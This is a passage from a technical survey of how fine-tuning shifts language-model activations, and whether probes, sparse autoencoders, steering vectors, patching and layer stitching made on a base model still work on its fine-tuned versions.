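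A direct test didn't confirm that lowering the learning rate increases sharpness. The researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps from a late checkpoint, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and if anything decreased slightly. The researchers suspect that the run was too short or that the different training data interfered. The link between sharpness and drift is therefore better supported than the claim that lowering the learning rate causes both. Whatever the cause, a learning rate that produces little drift in one base model may produce much more in another, so no single limit is safe for every model.

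### Longer training and successive rounds

In principle, longer training should also increase drift, but the increase need not be steady. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) saved a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and computed its CKA with the pretrained model. CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers but stayed stable in the early ones. These values are much lower than those for the published Mistral and OLMo 2 models. However, they are a poor guide to how fast a large model drifts, because the models in the study had at most 57 million non-embedding parameters, had been pretrained on only about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and had to learn to mark the answer to a question in a sentence instead of predicting the next word.

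Wu followed a far larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, through seven rounds of training. In each round, it learned to inflect words in another language, starting with Northern Sami and Navajo and ending with Amharic. A round consisted of 125 steps on 5,000 examples, with a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and fell to zero. Wu compared three ways of storing what the model learned:

- training a single LoRA correction through all seven rounds ("shared");
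- training a new LoRA correction in each round and then adding it permanently to the weights ("merged");
- leaving all the transformer's weights frozen and training only its N-gram memory, a table of vectors that the model looks up by the last two or three tokens and adds to the stream at the second layer.

After each round, Wu ran the model on mathematics and programming problems, which were not part of the training. The table gives relative drift from the base model on the mathematics problems, measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the output matrix.

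| Method | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | CKA after round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram memory | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% | 0.63 |
| Merged LoRA | 45% | 52% | 76% | 64% | 0.13 |
| Shared LoRA | 46% | 75% | 67% | 97% | 0.37 |

The first round accounts for a large part of the final drift in every row, which resembles the early rise in the principal angle. Later rounds partly undid earlier ones. If $v_j$ is the change in round $j$, the squared length of the total change is

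$$\Big\|\sum_j v_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_j \|v_j\|^2 + 2\sum_{a<b}\langle v_a, v_b\rangle.$$

If the changes had been in perpendicular directions, the last term would be zero, and the shared LoRA would have ended with a drift of 130% instead of 97%, the merged LoRA with 101% instead of 64%, and the N-gram memory with 69% instead of 26%. Multiplying the drift of one round by the number of rounds would therefore greatly overestimate the total. Seven rounds on seven languages, each with a fresh learning-rate schedule, also differ from one long run on a single task.

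The shared LoRA changed the mathematics activations most as measured by direct drift, but the merged LoRA changed them most as measured by CKA. The spread of drift across problems may explain the difference, though Wu didn't test this. With the shared LoRA, the median drift was 98% and the 95th percentile was 105%, so nearly all the problems moved by a similar amount. If much of that movement was in a common direction, CKA would ignore it. With the merged LoRA, the median was 53% and the 95th percentile was 114%, so a minority of problems moved much further than the rest, which can lower CKA sharply. Direct drift is the more relevant measure for patching.

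The amount of drift predicted the effect on behaviour poorly. The base model solved 56% of the mathematics problems, the shared-LoRA model 25%, and the merged-LoRA model 73%. Much of this difference came from formatting, because the scoring program couldn't read 56 of the base model's 128 answers, 96 of the shared-LoRA model's, and 33 of the merged-LoRA model's. Training had taught both LoRA models to reply with a single inflected word, so they may have changed most at the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its reply. Partway through a worked solution, the shared LoRA's drift was only 50 to 54%.

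The N-gram memory shows even more clearly why drift should not be treated as a measure of incompatibility. Every layer above the second has exactly the base model's weights, so copying the whole stream at one of those layers, for all tokens, from the trained model into the base model would reproduce the trained model's output exactly, despite the 26% drift. The same holds between two checkpoints from this series. On Navajo prompts, the stream moved by 62% between the round in which the model learned Navajo and the end of training, and all of that movement was a change in content that the same upper layers could process.

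Wu used one learning rate, one order of languages and one random seed for the Qwen model, and no run trained all the weights. In a separate series with Llama-3-8B, the methods ranked in the same order by drift on mathematics problems, with 69% for the shared LoRA, 39% for the merged LoRA and 5% for an added lookup table. The merged version was trained on more data than the other two, so that comparison is less controlled.

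### LoRA and full fine-tuning

A rank-16 correction can rotate only a few planes of the stream, as calculated earlier, yet LoRA produced drift of up to 97% in Wu's experiment. These results are compatible because low rank limits the number of directions that a layer's update can use, but not how far it moves the activations along them. Wu writes the change in a layer's output for a set of inputs $K$ as

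$$\|K\,\Delta W\|_F^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|Kv_j\|^2,$$

where $v_j$ are the input directions of the weight change $\Delta W$ and $\sigma_j$ are its singular values. A single direction with a large $\sigma_j$, along which all the inputs have a large component, can have more effect than a thousand directions that the inputs hardly use.

The most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning comes from outside language modelling. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with descriptions, to classify either satellite images or cat and dog breeds. The 80 runs covered every combination of the two datasets, the two methods, four learning rates and five random seeds. In a supplementary analysis of the satellite models, the average CKA with the pretrained image encoder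 was 0.82 for LoRA and 0.69 for full fine-tuning.

Xia also tested whether the models could still classify the everyday images in CIFAR-100, which were not part of the training. The original CLIP got 60% right. After training on satellite images, the average was 45% for LoRA and 11% for full fine-tuning, and after training on pet images, the averages were 58% and 9%.

Some of LoRA's advantage in these averages comes from having learned less. At the lowest learning rate, the LoRA models identified only 19% of the pets correctly, so it's unsurprising that they kept their other abilities. The same learning rate can also change the weights by different amounts in the two methods. LoRA applies the rate to two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, and $B$ normally starts at zero, so the product $BA$ can grow slowly at first. Comparing each method at its best setting avoids most of this problem. At those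 settings, LoRA reached 92% on pets and kept 52% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 91% and kept 5%.

LoRA doesn't always drift less than full fine-tuning. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which adapted a pretrained image encoder to outline polyps and skin lesions, found that LoRA drifted further at every layer, for both kinds of lesion and both LoRA ranks, when ranks and numbers of images were matched. An earlier analysis in the paper, in which these differed between the two kinds of lesion, had found that LoRA preserved the early layers better. LoRA probably drifted further because it used one learning rate throughout, while full fine-tuning used smaller rates for lower layers, so learning rates can matter more than the choice of method.

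The size of the trainable part and the task matter too. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) briefly trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases, then trained only a few rows or columns of each weight matrix. When they continued on the same paraphrase task or used a second one, the final layer's CKA with the briefly trained model stayed high however many rows or columns they trained. When they trained it to judge sentiment or grammaticality, CKA fell as they trained more rows or columns, mostly in the upper layers. A task close to what the model can already do seems to require less change in its activations.

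### Applying a step-0 dictionary to later checkpoints

Another way to check for drift is to train an SAE before fine-tuning, freeze it, and test it on the fine-tuned model's activations. If fine-tuning rotates the activation basis, the SAE should reconstruct the new activations less accurately, as happened in McCann's comparison of two distant pretraining checkpoints.

In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this check on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, over 200 steps of reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000002. Their SAEs reconstructed the outputs of individual weight matrices inside the layers, not the residual stream. The cosine between original and reconstructed activations fell slightly between step 0 and step 200, from 0.987 to 0.971 on one dataset and from 0.984 to 0.968 on the other. The reconstruction misses at least $1 - \cos^2$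 of the activations' squared length, and this lower bound rose from 2.6% to 5.7% on the first dataset.

Mao and colleagues also trained a dictionary on an equal mixture of activations from both checkpoints. It reached 0.971 at step 200, no better than the dictionary that had never seen that checkpoint, so the old feature directions evidently still described the activations well. However, features associated with stock phrases had become much harder to distinguish from those associated with details of the image, with either dictionary. This suggests that training changed how the model used a largely stable set of feature directions, as one would expect at such a low learning rate. If the optimiser was Adam, 200 steps could have moved each weight by only about 0.0004.

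Rofin and colleagues checked their principal angle measure using frozen, published SAEs with about 16,000 features each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, passed activations from four layers through the SAEs, and measured the distance between the base and fine-tuned models' feature values. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the angle. Like the angle, it also grew faster relative to the training loss at higher learning rates. Any two measures that rise throughout training will correlate strongly, so the agreement on learning rates is better evidence that the angle reflects real changes in the features.

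Other researchers assume that the dictionary stays stable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained a 256-feature SAE only on base-model activations and used it at every later checkpoint to help predict emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. It averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts before encoding them. This method can detect a steady shift, but useful predictions wouldn't show that each feature had kept its meaning.

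### Joining layers during training

Drift and reconstruction are indirect evidence about patching. The closest to a direct test across training settings comes from speech recognition. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech models, Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM, on recordings of five Chinese dialects. They trained only each model's text decoder, which is built from a language model. They used learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, for 391 updates each, and scored the transcripts by character error rate.

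At the lowest learning rate, FireRed-LLM improved smoothly, while Qwen3-ASR and MiMo-Audio got slightly worse before improving. At 0.0001, all three made far more errors within the first few updates. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered, but MiMo-Audio did not. At 0.001, none recovered. The loss on held-out speech barely reflected how severe the early failures were.

Wang and colleagues then built hybrids that used the pretrained model's layers up to some depth and the fine-tuned model's layers above it, or the reverse, with no translation between them. They varied the depth at which the two models were joined, using checkpoints from the first ten updates. The hybrids worked worst around the peak of the early failure, and the worst depth differed between models and between updates. By the tenth update, when recognition was recovering, the mismatch with the pretrained layers was generally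 smaller. More training therefore improved compatibility over this short period, although the weights had probably moved further from where they started.

A large rotation of the whole stream can't explain the failures. At a learning rate of 0.0001, ten updates can change a weight by about 0.001, which by the earlier estimate allows a rotation of at most about 4 degrees. A change concentrated in a few directions is more plausible. Suppose an update changes every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.0001, in a pattern that strengthens one pair of input and output directions. It then adds a singular value of $0.0001 \times 4096 \approx 0.4$ for that pair. The largest singular value of a random matrix with weights of typical size is about 2, so five such updates could produce a direction as strong as any in the original matrix. The runs had no warm-up, so Adam could take full-sized steps from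 the first update. The 20 warm-up steps in Rofin and colleagues' runs would have made these early updates smaller.

The hybrid results also don't fully distinguish incompatibility from damage. Near the peak, the fine-tuned model transcribed badly by itself, so a hybrid could fail because it contained damaged layers, even if both models used the same basis. A hybrid that performed worse than both the base and fine-tuned models would be stronger evidence that the two had become incompatible.

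In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided the early failure by starting with scaled-down updates from an earlier run and gradually returning to ordinary training. At the 0.0001 learning rate, the models' recognition of standard Mandarin still worsened later, towards the level of the original run. So avoiding a brief early failure doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its original abilities, and such a failure may not be the reason it loses them.

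This study trained at three learning rates but built hybrids at only one rate for each model (0.0001 for Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM, 0.00001 for MiMo-Audio) and only from the start of training. Loos and Eberle report that learning rate affects patching, but they patched the stored keys and values rather than the residual stream. Laubrock joined layers from finished checkpoints. No published study appears to have measured how well patching or stitching works in text models across a grid of learning rates and training lengths. Saved checkpoints from runs like those of Rofin and colleagues would be enough to do this. At each training loss, one could patch the residual stream at several layers and compare the result with the donor's own output. Fitting a rotation on separate text and repeating the patch would then show how much of any failure was due to a change of coordinates.

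Until someone does this, we can't name a principal angle beyond which patching fails. In the earlier two-token example, a patch reversed the model's answers even at an angle of 0 degrees, and with Wu's N-gram memory, patching the whole stream would work at any angle.

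## Do probes, SAEs and steering vectors made on the base model work on the fine-tuned one?

Researchers would rather reuse the tools they have built for a base model than build new ones for every fine-tuned version. These tools rely on particular directions in the residual stream, so how well they work after fine-tuning is evidence about whether those directions have kept their meaning. A linear probe uses one direction and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses thousands, but both only read the activations. With a steering vector, researchers change the model's output by adding the vector to the activations while the model runs. Patching also changes the activations, so steering is more like patching than probes or SAEs are.

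### Probes for harmful requests

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

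The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 questions in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. One asks how to kill a Python process, and another how to kill a person. Each probe took as input the average residual vector over the last eight tokens, and Tsatsos tested it on types of prompt that were not in its training data. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

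Tsatsos also computed each model's "safety direction", the average vector for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30 to 35 degrees and instruction tuning by 17 to 34 degrees. Yet the transferred probes' AUC differed from their AUC on the base model by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, it differed by −0.015 to +0.053.

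To see how much a turn should matter, suppose that the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. Their centres are a distance $D$ apart along a unit vector $u$. A probe computes $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a unit vector at an angle $t$ to $u$. The scores of the two centres then differ by $D\,(w \cdot u) = D\cos t$, but the scores within each cloud still have a spread of $\sigma$. The separation in units of the spread is therefore

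$$d' = \frac{D\cos t}{\sigma},$$

compared with $D/\sigma$ for a probe that points along $u$. The old probe keeps a share $\cos t$ of the separation, which is 87% for a turn of 30 degrees. The AUC follows from $\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average AUC of probes trained on the distilled models themselves.

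| Base model | Turn after distillation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Expected from the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.93 |

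The stable AUC is less surprising than the angles suggest, because even the full expected drop was only 0.03 to 0.05. The distilled models' classes were also slightly easier to separate, so comparing a transferred probe's AUC with its AUC on the base model understates the loss from transfer. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 below the distilled models' own probes.

Still, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% that the angles predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions that the probe doesn't read. For example, suppose the centres are 2 units apart along one axis, with a spread of 1. Fine-tuning keeps this gap but also moves the centres 1.15 units apart along a second axis. The line between them turns by 30 degrees, but the old probe, which reads only the first axis, still gets a separation of 2. If the spread along the second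 axis is also 1, the best new probe reaches $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.15^2} = 2.31$, and the old one keeps 87% of that, as the formula predicts. If the spread there is 2, the second axis is less useful, so the best new probe reaches only 2.08 and the old one keeps 96%.

In this example, fine-tuning has added content without changing the coordinates. Rotating the whole stream by 30 degrees would instead have shrunk the gap along the first axis to 1.73. The results fit added content somewhat better, although a rotation combined with better-separated classes could give similar AUCs. The evidence that the share exceeds the cosine is also tentative, because it comes from four distilled models. The share was above the cosine in only two of the four instruction-tuned models and below it in the others.

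Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation turned them about as much as it turned the safety direction, so the turn was not specific to safety. The distilled models' activations had moved a long way from those of their base models. In a preliminary run, the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same prompt was between 0.79 and 0.96, depending on the model family. For vectors of equal length, those cosines correspond to a distance between the vectors of 65% and 28% of their length.

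The same run included one checkpoint per family that other researchers had trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. For these checkpoints, the average cosine was at least 0.9998 and the drift was at most 1.8%. A large shared average can inflate such cosines, but it cancels in the safety direction, which also kept a cosine of at least 0.999. These checkpoints had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after the model changes, and they look like the easiest case for patching.

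### What a good AUC can hide

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but it changes which prompts a probe flags at a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUC hardly moved, so a constant offset between the two residual streams could be the cause. Anyone who reuses a probe as a filter should therefore reset its threshold on the new model.

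A probe may also transfer because the property is easy to detect from the words alone. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.840 for the one on Qwen2.5-32B. The Llama probe's transfer on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about anything deeper than wording. Laubrock describes a clearer case, using probes to distinguish AI-written German chat messages from human ones. A probe on the average input embedding, before any layer had processed the text, did about as well as probes on deep layers.

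Laubrock's probes transferred between base and fine-tuned checkpoints with little loss at the tokens of the text being judged, but only partly at the last position in the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. Changing the type of text could hurt performance more than changing the checkpoint. A probe trained on newspaper articles ranked AI and human texts in the wrong order when applied to chat messages in the same model. Before attributing a probe's failure to fine-tuning, researchers should therefore check that it works on the same texts in the base model.

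Probes for truth seem to transfer at least as well as those for harm. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a probe from the base model Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting its average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. The paper tested this method on six sets of statements, on topics such as cities, inventors and translations, each time leaving the tested set out of training. On a version with supervised fine-tuning only, the base model's probe was between 0.4 percentage points less accurate and 2.2 points more accurate than that version's own probe. On the full instruction-tuned model, it was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than that model's own probe.

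### Sparse autoencoders and the tokens that break them

An SAE has to rebuild the entire activation vector, so a change in almost any direction can hurt it. One common test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and lets the model continue. If $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activations set to zero, the share of the loss recovered is

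$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Tsatsos cites an early test, from 2024, on the chat version of Mistral-7B. An SAE trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the loss, and one trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. These percentages look high partly because they are measured against setting the whole layer to zero, which raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Both SAEs still added about 0.1 to the loss, but the difference between them was only about 0.01. The same experiment found similar transfer in the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

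These good results leave out a few tokens. Under 1% of activations have extreme lengths, mostly at the marker that begins a text and at some early line breaks, and SAEs trained on one model reconstruct them very badly in the other. If one token in 200 has a vector ten times as long as the rest, its squared length is about half that of the other 199 combined, so reconstructing it badly can ruin an average. Errors on the first token also affect later tokens, which attend to it. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with the original 800 million, fixed the problem.

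SAE transfer failed outright in Gemma v1 2B. A plausible reason is that the weights of its base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount. That difference could come from a rotated basis or from a great deal of new content. Fitting a rotation between the two models' residual streams and applying the SAE again would help distinguish these explanations.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* followed this up on a smaller scale. It applied published base-model SAEs to a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code and to MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. It tested each SAE on that SAE's original training data, excluding extreme tokens when calculating loss and variance.

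| Model | Cosine with base activations | Variance explained by the SAE | Loss added by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | – | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | – | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 0.67 | −10.27 | 4.21 |

Transfer declines mildly for the mathematics model and collapses for the Python model. Training on code may not be the cause of the collapse, because the Python model's developer started from the chat version of Gemma, for which transfer had already failed.

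A figure of −10.27 means the reconstruction error was about eleven times the variance of the activations. Misread features and a large constant shift between the two models' activations could both contribute to this. A constant shift doesn't change the variance, but it can increase the SAE's error without limit. It might also explain why the share of features that never fired on the sample fell from 48% in the base model to 0.1% in the Python model, and why most of the revived features fired only weakly. Subtracting the difference between the two models' average activations before applying the SAE would test this.

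### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning largely keeps the base model's feature directions but changes when and how strongly the features are active. This would explain how a base model's SAE could work on a chat model even if the two models' activations were not nearly the same.

One study trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. Switching from web text to chat conversations, still in the base model, raised the share of variance left unexplained by the SAEs by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2 to 3%, for a total of 7 to 8%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text, but comparing only the base model on web text with the chat model on conversations would have made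 it look like an effect of fine-tuning.

To test their explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on 10 million tokens of web text and selected those at which the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9. These made up about 13% of tokens in early and late layers and 17% in middle layers. They computed two numbers for them. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models:

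$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{ft}} - \mathrm{SAE}(h_{\text{ft}})\|^2}{\|h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

with both parts averaged over tokens. It was between 0.3 and 0.7. The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, and it was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation uses 100 features, so the two models had roughly 18 to 67 of them in common.

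The selection itself weakens the argument that similar activations don't explain the transfer. At least 83% of tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, so similar activations could explain most of the transfer, and reused features would be needed only to explain the rest.

For those tokens, an explained ratio below 1 is a weaker result than it appears. If the two activations have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the ratio's denominator is $2(1-c)$ times the squared length. An SAE that output only zeros would have an error of one squared length, giving a ratio of $1/(2(1-c))$, which is below 1 whenever $c$ is below 0.5. But at a cosine of 0.8, a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the SAE missed only 12 to 28% of the squared length, which is reasonable. The argument therefore depends on how far below 0.9 the selected cosines fall, and reporting the SAE's error separately for each range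 of cosines would show whether it holds.

The low feature overlap has the same weakness as Chopra's SAE comparison, because even a small change in the activations can swap many features. This result needs the same control with random noise.

I still would not dismiss the explanation, because McCann's SAE failed completely on a rotated copy of the same architecture, so an SAE can't rebuild just any vector. Minder and colleagues also found few features specific to the chat model when they used crosscoders. If the activations are similar or the features are reused, the old directions would still describe the fine-tuned model's stream. The two possibilities differ in how much of the content has changed, but a patch works in either case as long as later layers respond to the directions as before.

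Transfer seems least reliable in the last layers, where drift is usually largest. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. SAEs trained on its base version behaved much like those trained on its instruction-tuned version at five depths, from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, their effects on the loss diverged.

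*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports a weak result. An SAE trained on the last layer of the base Qwen3-1.7B explained 50% of the variance in the instruction-tuned version's activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 between original and reconstruction. Without the same figures for the base model on the same prompts, it's unclear how much of this shortfall is due to fine-tuning. The SAE had scored higher, at 82% and 0.90, in a previous check that mistakenly used activations from four layers earlier. Explained variance can therefore be high even on a layer the SAE wasn't trained on, perhaps because a few large components dominate the activations.

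### Steering vectors within a family

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its residual stream at every token. They then moved each set of vectors into related models of the same size. The table gives the average score, in percent, on six mathematics tests.

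| Recipient | No vectors | Own vectors | From base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 | – | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 | 16.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 | – | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 14.3 | 42.8 | 23.4 | 15.8 | – |
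| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 3.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 3.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 | – | – |

Nearly every transfer helped, but most helped much less than the recipient's own vectors. Sinii and colleagues express each result as a share of the gain from the recipient's own vectors. The mathematics vectors score −0.34 in the instruction-tuned 7B model, a loss of only one percentage point. The score looks large because that model's own vectors added just three points.

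Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the underlying directions. The gains only partly support this, because much of the vectors' effect may be shallow. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they trained a vector for the last layer alone and found that it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. Such a vector should work in any related model that converts its final state into words in much the same way, even if its middle layers have changed.

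The prompt format also mattered. In the Llama results above, both versions used the same template. When the instruction-tuned model used a different template, it scored 11.8% without vectors, 11.7% with the base model's vectors and 26.1% with its own. Its own vectors, trained with that template, did not improve the base model's score. Some of the gain evidently depends on the format in which the vectors were trained, so a format mismatch can look like an incompatible activation space.

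### Why writing may need a closer match than reading

Suppose that the later layers of the recipient respond most strongly to changes along a unit vector $g$, and that a researcher adds a steering vector $v$ at an angle $t$ to it. For small changes, the effect on the output is proportional to

$$g \cdot v = \|v\|\cos t.$$

A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the intended effect, as for a probe. The remaining part of $v$ has length $\|v\|\sin t$, which is half the vector's length at 30 degrees. A probe ignores everything perpendicular to its own direction, but a steering vector adds that part to the residual stream, where it can affect every later layer. When a vector is added at each layer, as in the experiments of Sinii and colleagues, the side effects of one also change the activations to which the next is added.

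Steering also requires a direction that the model uses, and a direction can separate two classes well without the model using it. This is a problem even within a single model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared two kinds of steering vector for nine behaviours in 18 models. Vectors trained to produce the behaviour scored 0.68 on average, while the best directions extracted from activations without training scored 0.17. The two kinds were nearly equal for writing in bullet points, but the extracted directions did not help at all for talking like a pirate. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that steering was ineffective in a base model with 270 million parameters, even though the model had more tool-specific SAE features than its instruction-tuned version.

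If a direction found in the base model fails to steer the fine-tuned model, it may never have been a good steering direction, so the first check is whether it steers the base model.

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Du and colleagues, who used the same truth directions as probes and as steering vectors. They added the direction to make Llama-3.1-8B call a false statement true, or subtracted it for the reverse, and measured how much of the possible change in the answer this achieved. In the fine-tuned versions, the base model's direction achieved between 0.66 and 0.92 of the possible change, and the fine-tuned models' own directions came within 0.04 of these figures. However, the task was easy to steer because the model only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE" after four worked examples, so side effects that would spoil a long mathematics solution were unlikely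 to show.

Tsatsos ran no steering test and Sinii and colleagues ran no probes, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning disrupts reading a property from the activations less than it disrupts steering that same property. The outcomes may differ because the tasks were different.

The direction of transfer made a clearer difference. Base-model vectors gave the instruction-tuned models 55 to 94% of the gain they got from their own vectors, while instruction-tuned vectors gave the base models only 28 to 38%. Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they patched hidden states between checkpoints to make a model judge a false statement as true. States from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but states from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones,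 which the base model can't always use.

Another, more mundane explanation for the steering vector results is that an instruction-tuned model already answers questions in a usable form, so its vectors don't have to make it do so. The smaller Qwen base model scored 0.5% without any vectors and probably needed this help most.

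## Can the lower layers of one checkpoint drive the upper layers of the other?

Probes and steering vectors test only a few directions in the residual stream. Model stitching is a broader test. A researcher feeds the output of one model's lower layers into another model's upper layers and checks whether the hybrid still works. The upper layers then depend entirely on the first model's activations at every token.

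### Stitching with and without a trained layer

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the technique to test whether different image classifiers capture the same information. They joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, AlexNet, with a small trained "stitching layer" in between. AlexNet's first answer was wrong for 43% of images. When the lower layers came from a network trained on the same images, the hybrid's error was also 43% with the joint after the first layer and 50% after the fifth. Without the stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, expect separately trained language models to fail in the same way when joined without a stitching layer.

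Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, revived the method and defined a stitching penalty. If $B_{\le\ell}$ is the lower part of one network, $A_{>\ell}$ the upper part of the other, $s$ the stitching layer and $L$ the loss, the penalty is

$$\min_s L(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}) - L(A).$$

They kept $s$ simple, so that it could align the two networks but not learn the task. They could then join separately trained networks of the same design at any layer with little loss of accuracy, sometimes despite a low CKA.

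Direct stitching leaves out the trained layer $s$. Bansal and colleagues describe it as an extreme that fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. It is the strictest version of the test because a trained layer can always learn to pass activations through unchanged, so the best one does at least as well as none. Direct stitching also excludes the possibility that a trained layer succeeds for the wrong reason. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that hybrids of small image networks could be accurate even when the lower part ended much deeper in its own network than the point where the upper part began. They suspect that the stitching layer finds activations that happen to give similar answers, instead of reproducing the ones the upper layers expect.

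The test checks only whether the two checkpoints use the same coordinates. If fine-tuning changed the content of the activations but not their basis, the hybrid should run normally and give different answers. A small rotation might also go unnoticed. If fine-tuning turned every plane of the stream by 10 degrees, the upper layers would still receive 98% of each intended signal. A working hybrid therefore puts an upper limit on the size of any rotation but doesn't show that there is none.

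### Hybrids of Apertus and OLMo 2

Laubrock directly stitched together checkpoints of the same language model, doing this for both Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model has 32 layers, and its developers had published the weights after each stage of training. Each hybrid took its embeddings and lower layers from either the base model or the supervised fine-tuned version, and its upper layers, final normalisation and output matrix from the other.

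All the hybrids wrote fluent text. On 40 texts, their perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among) was 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. The average loss of the best and worst hybrids differed by only 0.11 for Apertus and 0.14 for OLMo 2, whereas averaging the weights of separately trained Pythia models raised the loss by at least 4.60. Such small differences would be very unlikely if fine-tuning had scrambled the basis. But perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, so it would not reveal a mismatch in something that few tokens require.

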